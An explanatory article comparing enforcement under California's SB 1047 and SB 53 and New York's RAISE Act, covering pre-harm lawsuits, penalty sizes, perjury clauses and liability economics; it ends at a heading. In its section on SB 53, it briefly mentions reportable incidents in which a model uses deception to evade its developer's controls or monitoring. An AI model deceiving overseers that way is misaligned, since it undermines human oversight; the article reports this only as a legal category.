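# Pre-harm lawsuits, penalty size and perjury in California's and New York's frontier AI bills

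## The three bills and how a state enforces a civil law

SB 1047 and SB 53 in California and the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in New York are bills about the most powerful AI models, often called "frontier" models. Each bill requires the companies that train such models to plan against disasters and lets the state's attorney general (AG), its chief legal officer, sue companies that fail in their duties. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026.

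### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other advocacy groups sponsored it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. In an analysis for a June hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the models it covered as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The Assembly amended the bill twice in August and, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16. The Senate accepted the changes the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to the law firm Foley (2024), he objected to its choice of which models to cover.

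The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to developers of a "covered model", one whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at average cloud prices. Further training of a covered model ("fine-tuning") produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that spent $10 million or less fine-tuning someone else's model therefore did not become the developer of a covered model by doing so.

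Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety document, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". It had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the AG. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage of certain kinds, or something of comparable gravity. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer also had to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2026, report any safety incident to the AG within 72 hours, and produce a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

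### SB 53

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records a Senate vote of 37 to 0, when the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Amendments that summer added the duties on safety documents. The legislature passed the final version in September 2025, Newsom signed it on the 29th, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

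The signed text of SB 53, which the online archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the same developer. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. SB 53 drops SB 1047's $100 million test of training cost.

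SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a safety document explaining how the company assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a short report with each new model and must tell the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers, but it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Its penalty clause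 applies only to large developers, so the act sets no fine for smaller ones that breach their duties.

### The RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Bores introduced the Assembly bill on 5 March 2025, and both chambers passed it on 12 June. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* gives the votes as 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. The text they passed, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models, and it exempted universities doing academic research. Large developers had to write a safety document, publish it with redactions, install safeguards and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not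 deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage.

Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, the date on the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the legislature's promise to pass agreed changes later, a practice called a chapter amendment. Hochul announced such an agreement in a memorandum issued with her signature. Legislators introduced the amending bill on 8 January 2026. Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

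The New York amendment, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the article that the legislature had passed in June and put a new one in its place, much of it word for word from SB 53. The $500 million revenue test replaced the test of computing cost, and the ban on deploying a model at unreasonable risk disappeared. Developers in New York still have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also requires large frontier developers to give a new office in its Department of Financial Services a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York's statute, unlike California's, has no whistleblower protections. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

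### How an enforcement suit runs

These bills are almost entirely civil laws. They impose duties and enforce them with financial penalties and court orders rather than prison. An attorney general who thinks a company has broken one has to sue and persuade a court, and cannot fine the company directly.

Enforcement starts with an investigation, and the bills differ in how much information they give the attorney general (AG). SB 1047 would have required companies to send incident reports to the California AG, who could also demand unredacted copies of the safety document and the audit report. The RAISE Act as passed gave New York's AG a similar right to see the safety document. SB 53 gives the AG no such right. It requires companies to keep the redacted passages for five years and to send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which may forward them to other state agencies. Employees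 with evidence of a breach can go to the AG directly. An AG can also issue subpoenas, which are formal demands for documents or testimony, as in any other investigation.

If the evidence points to a breach, the AG files a complaint, the document that opens a civil case. In it, the AG identifies the company, the duty and the facts, and asks the court for particular orders. The company answers, both sides exchange documents and question witnesses, and they often settle. If the case goes to trial, the AG must prove the breach by a "preponderance of the evidence", the ordinary standard in civil courts. This means showing that the breach more likely happened than not.

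How hard it is to prove a violation depends on the duty. Whether a company published a document is close to a yes-or-no question. Whether it took "reasonable care" to prevent a critical harm, as SB 1047 required, is a judgment about its conduct. The bill's final text gave courts four considerations to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety document, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the document compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

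Once the AG has proved a breach, the court chooses the remedy. The penalty figures in these bills are maximums, and SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act tie the amount to the severity of the violation. New York's amended act allows one penalty without a court case. After notice and a hearing, the new office can impose $1,000 a day on a company that fails to file its disclosure statement or files a false one.

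### Penalties, damages, injunctions and criminal charges

A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a law. A company can owe one even if nobody lost anything, unless the statute requires a loss. Penalties under SB 1047 would have gone into a state fund for enforcing laws that protect public rights.

Damages compensate people for a loss, so a court cannot award them without one. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code already makes people liable for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. SB 1047 would have let the AG recover damages too, along with punitive damages, an extra sum that punishes especially bad conduct. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act provide for neither. Both versions of the RAISE Act also bar private lawsuits for breaches of the act, but they leave people's rights under other laws intact.

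An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. An order to withdraw a product can cost a company far more than a fine. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed both listed injunctions among the attorney general's remedies. The enforcement clauses of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act list only the penalty.

In a criminal case, unlike a civil case, a prosecutor brings the charge, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison. Of the three bills, only SB 1047 raised the possibility of a criminal charge. Until August 2024, it required a company officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, the crime of wilfully making a material statement that one knows to be false, under oath or in a formal declaration.

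If a company releases a model without writing the safety document and nobody gets hurt, there are no damages to claim, but the state can seek a civil penalty if the statute allows one without harm. A court might also order the company to write the document if the statute provides for injunctions. A prosecutor has no perjury case unless an officer swore that the document existed.

### Three choices in every bill

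A law of this sort has to specify what event lets the state sue. The legislature can allow suits over any breach of duty or only over breaches on a fixed list. It can also require that the breach has already hurt someone or imminently threatens to, which removes most of the AG's power to act before an accident. The Assembly's August 2024 amendments added this requirement to SB 1047's penalty for developers but not to its provision allowing injunctions.

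The drafter must also decide whether the penalty is a flat dollar amount or a share of something that grows with the project, such as the cost of the computing used to train the model. Either kind of penalty can be higher for a repeat violation.

Finally, a law may require a company to swear to its claims. The strictest version is a certificate under penalty of perjury, which exposes the officer who signs it to a criminal charge. A signed statement without the perjury clause still ties a named person to the claim, but at much lower personal risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require neither. They prohibit false or misleading statements, and if a large developer makes one, the company pays a civil penalty.

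The table shows these choices in five versions of the bills. The row for SB 1047 before August 2024 uses the text the California Legislature printed on 3 July 2024.

| Version | What lets the state seek a penalty | Maximum penalty | What the company must swear to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 before August 2024 | Any breach, from 2026 | 10% of the model's compute cost; 30% for repeats | Compliance, under penalty of perjury |
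| SB 1047 as passed | A breach that causes harm or an imminent public safety risk, from 2026 | 10% of the model's compute cost; 30% for repeats | Nothing under oath; an officer signs a compliance statement |
| SB 53 as signed | Missing or deficient document, false statement, unreported incident, or breach of own framework | $1 million per violation | Nothing |
| RAISE as passed | Any breach of the safety and transparency duties | $10 million; $30 million for repeats | Nothing |
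| RAISE as amended | Same list as SB 53 | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | Nothing under oath; files an ownership disclosure |

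## Suing before harm occurs under SB 1047

Section 22606 of SB 1047 set out when California's Attorney General could sue and what a court could then order. Under the February 2024 version, a court could fine a developer for any breach but could grant an injunction only if harm had occurred or was an imminent risk. The California Legislature printed ten amended versions of the bill between March and August. The version that passed in August applied the harm condition to fines instead, so a court could grant an injunction over any breach.

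### The enforcement section from February to July

Wiener's original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), provided that if the Attorney General (AG) had "reasonable cause to believe that a person is violating this chapter", the AG "shall commence a civil action". The version that passed uses "may", which leaves the decision to the AG.

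The February text set out the remedies a court could award in separate paragraphs. One covered injunctions, restraining orders and similar orders, including an order to delete the model and its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A court could grant these "only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Another covered damages and an order for a full shutdown of the model and all its copies. A third set the civil penalty as a share of the model's development cost. The harm condition applied only to the paragraph on injunctions and deletion, so the AG could have sought a penalty over a missing document the day after the breach.

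Read literally, the bill would also have let the AG seek a full shutdown without any harm, because the shutdown order sat outside the paragraph containing the harm condition. Legislative staff read the section differently. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, grouped injunctions, deletion, damages and shutdown together and added that "these remedies are only available in response to harm" or an imminent risk. Nobody ever had to settle which reading was right. Neither the bill nor the staff analysis attached any harm condition to penalties.

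This power alarmed developers because the state could have sought a large penalty over a poor forecast about a model that did not yet exist. The February bill required a developer to decide, before training began, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. A developer that could do so escaped most of the other duties, but a determination that ignored foreseeable risks did not count. Amendments in March softened this. The California Legislature's text of 8 April treats a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant, provided it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. The April text keeps the earlier wording on suits and penalties.

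In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption for models that developers had judged safe, along with the good-faith clause. Every developer of a covered model now had to write a safety document and assess its model's risks. The committee also replaced a duty to "refrain from" releasing a dangerous model with a plain prohibition, because its staff worried that "refrain" required a developer only to try. Both changes let the AG seek penalties for more kinds of breach. The committee did not change the trigger for lawsuits, but the California Legislature analysis for its 18 June hearing records that Wiener promised to restructure the enforcement scheme with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

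The text of 3 July still allowed a penalty for any violation on or after 1 January 2026. Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, wrote in a letter of 23 July that the state could sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". Anthropic also asked the legislature to drop deletion of a model's weights as a remedy, so the bill still allowed it at that point. The official digest of an intermediate version, in Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener*, gives both the AG and the state's Labor Commissioner the right to sue, but the version that passed gives it to the AG alone.

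### What changed in August

Wiener announced amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups behind the bill, gave the sponsors' account of them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that developers could now face civil penalties "only for violations that actually cause harm" or cause an imminent risk. The legislature printed the new text on 19 August and amended it again on 22 August.

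The final California Legislature text is narrower than Calvin's summary in one way and broader in another. It would have let a court impose the penalty for a violation that kills or injures someone, damages property or leads to its theft or misuse, or for one that constitutes "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". It is narrower because the violation itself must cause the harm. If a model injured someone and its developer had also failed to publish a safety document, the AG would have had to connect the missing document to the injury. But the penalty clause sets no minimum size for the harm. It does not use the bill's term "critical harm", so one injured person could have been enough.

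The clause on imminent risk is harder to interpret because the bill defines neither "imminent" nor "threat", and the grammar leaves unclear whether a threat to public safety must also be imminent. A cautious court would probably have applied "imminent" to both "risk" and "threat", since allowing penalties for any threat at all would have undone most of the amendment.

The final text allows "Injunctive or declaratory relief" and sets no condition for it. (Declaratory relief is a ruling on whether someone has broken the law, without an order to do anything about it.) Calvin described this as bringing the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called that bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". The bar may have been lower than he suggested. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983),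 a case about a county ordinance, the California Supreme Court held that when a government body sues under a law that expressly provides for injunctions and will probably win, judges start from a presumption that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant. SB 1047 expressly provided for injunctions, so the AG could have invoked the same presumption.

The August amendments also deleted the references to full shutdown and deletion as remedies, which made such orders less likely but still possible. A court could have used an ordinary injunction to stop a developer from offering a model, and the section also allowed any other relief the court thought appropriate. Deletion would have been difficult to obtain, because locking the weights away would usually protect the public just as well.

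| Version | What let the state seek a penalty from a developer | What let a court grant an injunction | Shutdown and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced in February, and as amended on 8 April | Any violation | Harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Both named; the harm condition covers deletion and, in the staff's reading, shutdown |
| June, as committee staff described it | Any violation | Harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Both named; harm condition covers both |
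| 3 July | Any violation from 2026 | Conditions written into the bill | Both named |
| As passed in August | A violation from 2026 that causes harm or constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety | No condition in the bill; ordinary California standards | Neither named |

As amended, SB 1047 did not limit the AG to suing after a catastrophe, but a newspaper reader in August 2024 could easily have concluded that it did. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic had proposed holding companies responsible for causing catastrophes in place of pre-harm enforcement, and that Wiener believed the amendments took the company's concerns into account. Both statements were fair, but together they suggest that the bill dropped pre-harm enforcement entirely.

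Section 22606 still let the AG sue over any violation of the act. The August harm condition limited only the penalty on developers, and a single injury or an imminent danger could satisfy it. Smaller penalties had no harm condition. The AG could seek them from data-centre operators that failed to check customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, from auditors who broke the audit rules, and from developers that retaliated against whistleblowers in breach of the Labor Code. The AG could also seek an injunction to enforce any duty in the act. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) complained that the AG could still enforce the whole bill through injunctions, "including before any harm has occurred".

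### A developer that skips its tests

The difference between the July and August texts is easiest to see in a case where no harm has occurred yet. Suppose SB 1047 had become law, and in March 2026 a developer finishes training a covered model using $200 million worth of computing. In its safety document, the developer promised to test whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. Because the launch date is close, it skips the tests and releases the model, and nobody is hurt.

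The developer has broken several duties. The final text required it to assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and to follow its safety document as written. Within 30 days of release, it had to send the AG a compliance statement reporting the outcome of the assessment, which it cannot do honestly.

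Under the July text, the AG can win a penalty by proving that the developer released the model without ever making the assessment. Missing records, internal messages or one employee's testimony could prove that there was no assessment. The court can then impose up to $20 million, which is 10% of the compute cost. The AG needs no evidence that the model is dangerous, although a judge choosing a sum below the maximum might want some. If the July text kept the conditions for injunctions that staff had described in June, the AG would have had to show harm or an imminent risk to get the model pulled from the market.

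Under the version of SB 1047 that passed, the attorney general (AG) would struggle to win a penalty for a skipped safety test before anyone is hurt, because the AG must show that the violation constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Skipping a test does not change what the model can do, and it leaves the AG without the results that would have been the natural evidence of danger. The AG would have to hire experts to test the public version of the model, or find a whistleblower who had seen worrying behaviour during training. If the experts got working instructions for a weapon out of the model, the AG would have a serious argument, though the developer would reply that no one was about to use them. If the experts found nothing, there would be no penalty.

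On penalties alone, the August text favors a developer that never runs the tests over one that runs them, finds a dangerous capability and releases the model anyway, because the second developer has created the documents that prove the AG's case. The other duties reduce this problem. The yearly outside audit from 2026 would expose the missing tests, and the developer would have to send the AG a redacted copy of the audit report, though exposure matters less when no fine can follow.

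Under the final text, the AG could ask for an injunction. The breach is easy to prove. To show irreparable injury, the AG would argue that nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model, especially if the developer has published the weights and strangers have copied them. The developer would answer that no harm has occurred. A likely compromise is an order to run the tests by a certain date, perhaps with access suspended in the meantime. A suspension would hurt the developer, but an order only to test would cost it just what it should have spent before the launch, plus the state's legal fees if the court awards them. A company that expected only an order to test would have little reason to test on time.

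### Anthropic's case for waiting until harm

In its letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature made all its proposed changes. The company objected most to what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement".

The July bill required a safety document with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and required developers to consider guidance that state agencies had yet to write. Suits for penalties would enforce those standards. Anthropic granted that this might work in a mature industry with known best practices, but argued that best practices in AI safety were still a research question. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting a voluntary safety policy that Anthropic described as the first of its kind in the industry, and they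 found "many ambiguities" when they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that a legislature or an agency was likely to be worse at foreseeing how its rules would apply, and that companies would end up paying for compliance that prevented nothing. It also argued that strict rules this early might commit the whole industry to poor methods for years.

Anthropic also worried about who would enforce the standards. The July bill would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would write guidance and advise the attorney general on possible violations. Anthropic argued that the division's mandate was broad and vague, that the state agencies lacked "firsthand experience developing frontier models", and that an office with so much latitude could act on its own opinions or political agenda.

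In a letter quoted in the California Legislature analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce had made a related complaint, calling an earlier version of the bill a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to establish whether a model was dangerous before training it but could only find out by training it. A penalty for any breach would have made this problem costly for developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, which was an objection to the bill as a whole more than to the conditions for penalties. Calvin explained the August limit on penalties as a response to "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement", but did not name the stakeholders.

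In place of pre-harm suits, Anthropic proposed what it called deterrence. A developer would have to publish a safety document, but the state would not dictate its contents. If the document fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a downstream user was partly responsible. Anthropic contrasted this with the law on other products. Courts do not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic thought it fair for the developer to owe a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

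The company did not want to abolish pre-harm enforcement altogether. Its detailed list of changes kept it for three situations:

- a developer fails to develop, publish or implement a safety document
- a developer makes materially false statements about that document
- there is an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety

The August penalty clause restricted pre-harm penalties more than Anthropic had asked. A developer that published no safety document could not be fined until harm or an imminent risk appeared, whereas Anthropic would have let the state sue immediately. Anthropic's list also covered a developer that skipped its own promised tests, because it had failed to implement its document. A summary elsewhere in the same letter is narrower, limiting pre-harm suits to "honesty and transparency", and a developer that skipped its tests without lying about it might not have been covered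 under that wording. The legislature restricted injunctions less than Anthropic wanted, allowing them for every duty in the act. The amendments did not simply copy the letter, and Wiener had promised to restructure enforcement five weeks before Anthropic sent it.

### The reply from the economics of liability

Anthropic conceded the premise of the main reply to its letter when it wrote that it did not believe the private sector had "adequate incentives to manage these risks effectively". In a 1984 paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell compared liability, under which a company pays after harm, with regulation, under which it must follow rules beforehand. He explained when the threat of paying damages gives a company enough reason to be careful.

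Two of his four considerations favour liability. Companies usually know more than officials about their own risks and about what precautions cost. Liability is also cheaper to administer, because courts act only in the minority of cases where harm occurs, while a regulator has to check everybody. The other two favour regulation. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, and it may never be sued, for instance because the victims cannot trace the harm to it.

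For catastrophes, the most important point is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, though nobody has measured such a probability. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year, so it would make sense for society to spend up to that much each year to remove the danger. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay more than $10 billion, however large the judgment, so its expected liability is at most $10 million a year. If it considers only that liability, it would spend no more than $10 million a year to remove the danger.

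This gap can lead a company to skip safeguards that are worth having. Suppose a programme of tests and safeguards costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of disaster, which saves society $50 million a year in expected harm. If the company must pay for any harm it causes, the programme reduces its expected liability only from $10 million to $5 million, so the company will not spend $30 million on it.

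The result is a little better under a rule of reasonable care, the standard in SB 1047's final text. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing if a disaster happens anyway, so taking care saves it the whole $10 million. It would therefore pay for an $8 million programme, which it would not do if it were liable regardless of care. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows more generally that a company able to pay only part of the harm may still take proper care under a negligence rule, as long as its assets are not too far below the harm. In this example they are too far below, so the company still does not pay for the $30 million programme.

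A company's worth hardly matters when the penalty does not depend on harm. If a model used $500 million of computing, the maximum first penalty under the July text is $50 million, which a company worth $10 billion can pay. If the company expects the AG to catch it and win the full amount more than 60% of the time, the expected penalty exceeds the programme's $30 million cost, so the programme is cheaper. Those odds are plausible when the law requires published documents and outside audits.

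The California Legislature's June 2024 analysis quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms. A fine imposed after a mass-casualty attack might deter other developers, but it would not help the people killed in it.

### How far each argument goes

Shavell's point about inability to pay is strong for the largest disasters but weak for smaller ones. SB 1047 counted $500 million of damage as a critical harm. A company worth $10 billion could pay that twenty times over, so the prospect of damages gives it a proper incentive to prevent harms of that size, provided the victims can prove their case. As companies grow, the argument applies to fewer harms. A developer worth $100 billion could pay for the whole loss in the example above, so for that developer the argument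 applies only to harms beyond $100 billion. The bill would also have let a court hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and this would have frustrated recovery. That would have stopped a developer from hiding its assets in a sister company, but it would not have helped victims recover losses larger than the group's combined assets.

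Compulsory insurance would address the problem more directly by adding an insurer's money to the developer's, and insurers have their own reasons to demand safety tests before setting a price. In August, Anthropic mentioned insurance regulation to Newsom as one possible incentive. SB 1047 did not list insurance among developers' duties, and it might have been hard to find an insurer willing to cover $100 billion in losses from a single model.

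Even if a company could pay, liability deters it only to the extent that it believes in the risk. Anthropic presented deterrence as attractive to sincere sceptics of catastrophic risk, who could decline to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". Suppose the company in the example puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, while the true figure is one in a thousand. It expects to pay $10,000 a year in liability and will spend almost nothing on precautions. If the disaster happens, the company loses its $10 billion and the public bears the other $90 billion. This seems to be the weakest point in Anthropic's proposal, since the threat of liability has the least effect on the developers most likely to skip safety work.

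Anthropic's argument is strongest against rules whose content the state has to judge. Whether a set of tests gives "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe was a research question in 2024, and a regulator that got it wrong could have done serious damage. If the $30 million programme in the example reduced no risk, a penalty that forced companies to adopt it would waste $30 million per company each year and perhaps push out a better method. Shavell's framework allows for such mistakes, which is why he counted private parties' superior knowledge in favour of liability.

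Still, waiting for harm does not solve the lack of expertise. Under Anthropic's proposal, a judge or jury would have to decide after a disaster whether the developer's safety document had fallen short of best practice. That is much the same technical question, and they would have less expertise than an agency. But unlike an agency acting early, they would know how the disaster happened, and best practice would have had time to settle.

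The August amendments also removed much of what Anthropic had criticized. According to Calvin, they abolished the Frontier Model Division, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and required developers to record specific tests before release instead of specifying them before training. Some of the difficulty remained, because "reasonable care" is also a matter of judgment and another state agency took over the power to issue guidance. But the looser standards weakened the case for limiting penalties, and the legislature loosened the standards and limited the penalties at the same time.

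The August text also applied the limit on penalties to every duty of the developer, whether or not the duty needed technical judgment. Nobody needs firsthand experience of building frontier models to see that a company published no safety document, or that it promised a test and never ran it. The knowledge argument does not justify withholding a fine in those cases, and Anthropic did not use it that way, since its list kept them open to suit. Shavell concluded in 1984 that a sensible system would use liability and regulation together. SB 1047 could have done this by fining breaches that anyone can check and leaving the rest to liability after harm. The August text left the checkable breaches to injunctions, so the developer in the example would probably have been ordered to run its tests late.

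## Suing over missing or broken safety documents under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York both have laws that let the attorney general (AG) sue a developer before anyone gets hurt. The final text of SB 1047 allowed fines on developers only after harm or when danger was imminent, but allowed injunctions for any breach. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act let a court impose a fine without any harm, but only for a short list of breaches, and neither act mentions the AG seeking an injunction.

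### The four breaches in SB 53

SB 53's enforcement clause is section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, which runs to two sentences in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). A large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a document that the act requires, or produces one that does not comply
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits
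- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its own frontier AI framework

Only the AG can bring the suit, and the AG need not prove that the breach had any consequences.

SB 53 requires other documents besides the framework. Under the full act, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the report that a large developer publishes with each new or substantially modified model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

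The AG can also challenge what a document contains, because the clause requires a "compliant" one. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds at which it treats a model's abilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. A framework that omits a topic is plainly deficient, but one that covers it in a single bland sentence is much harder to challenge.

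Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires a developer to report involve injury. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A company would not have to report, for example, that a foreign intelligence service had copied its weights if nobody was injured. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The only reportable incident that needs no victim is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, and it counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

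SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks annually and retain the passages they redact, but it doesn't list either duty among those that carry penalties. A developer that skipped the review would be liable only if its own framework had promised one. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue on their own behalf under the Labor Code.

SB 53's list of violations is closer to the three situations in which Anthropic would have allowed early suits than to any version of SB 1047, but it adds unreported incidents and leaves out imminent risk. If the AG learned that a released model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the AG would have no claim under section 22757.15 as long as the developer had published its documents, told the truth in them and followed its framework.

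### New York's bar on risky releases

Under the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the attorney general could sue over any violation of section 1421, which contained all the developer's duties. In the text that AGORA reproduces, those duties included not deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek a penalty, an injunction or both for a violation of that duty, without waiting for the harm to occur.

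The bar also covered some internal use, because the June text defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model, with exceptions for training, development, evaluation and compliance with the law. A company that kept a dangerous model to itself but used it to run its own computer systems could have broken the rule. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count a model as deployed only when a third party gets access to it.

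*New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, described the ban on deployment as covering models that the developer had determined to be unreasonably risky. The June text does not require that determination. The test is whether deployment "would create" the risk, so a court could have ruled against a developer that had sincerely concluded its model was safe.

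The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to that open standard, saying the bill gave the AG "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. This overstates the AG's power, since the AG would only have chosen which releases to challenge and a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. But the judge would have had little guidance. SB 1047's final text at least listed considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and the June text of RAISE listed none. Governor Hochul made a similar complaint about the whole bill in her signing memorandum, which DWT quotes, writing that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

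The amendment, the New York State Senate's S. 8828, deleted both the bar and the duty to install safeguards. A large developer must now publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. It could publish a finding that its model poses a grave danger and release the model the same day without breaching the act, unless its own framework ruled out the release. The amended act forbids deployment only when a large developer has not filed its ownership disclosure or has not paid its share of the new office's costs.

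The June text may have been in effect for about a week. It was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which is 19 March 2026 if counted from Hochul's signature on 19 December 2025. On 27 March, Hochul signed the amendment that moved the starting date to 1 January 2027. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) still shows the June enforcement section as part of the General Business Law.

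### The amended list in New York

Section 1427 of the amended act (Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026) repeats California's four breaches almost word for word, but the underlying duties are somewhat stricter. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics. A New York developer also needs the state office's agreement to send its internal-risk summaries less often than every three months, whereas a California developer only has to notify the state of another reasonable schedule.

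New York's list can also grow without a new statute. The amended act lets the office in the Department of Financial Services write regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements, including a duty to send it the frameworks. A developer that ignored such a regulation would arguably have failed to transmit a document required under the article, which is one of the four breaches. DWT contrasts this with California, where the agency overseeing SB 53 has no broad rulemaking power.

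The table compares the AG's remedies against a large developer under the two enacted laws and the June text. "None" means the act itself provides no remedy for the AG.

| What the developer does | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes no safety document | Penalty | Penalty, injunction | Penalty |
| Covers every topic but plans unreasonably weak safeguards | None | Penalty, injunction | None |
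| Departs from its own safety document | Penalty | Penalty, injunction | Penalty |
| Fails to report an incident | Penalty | Penalty, injunction | Penalty |
| Releases a model that poses an unreasonable risk | None | Penalty, injunction | None |
| Discards records that it has to keep | None | Penalty, injunction | None |

The June text was also stricter on incidents than the table suggests, because it required developers to report a wider range of them. Theft of model weights counted even if no one was injured, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

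### What the AG can do without an injunction

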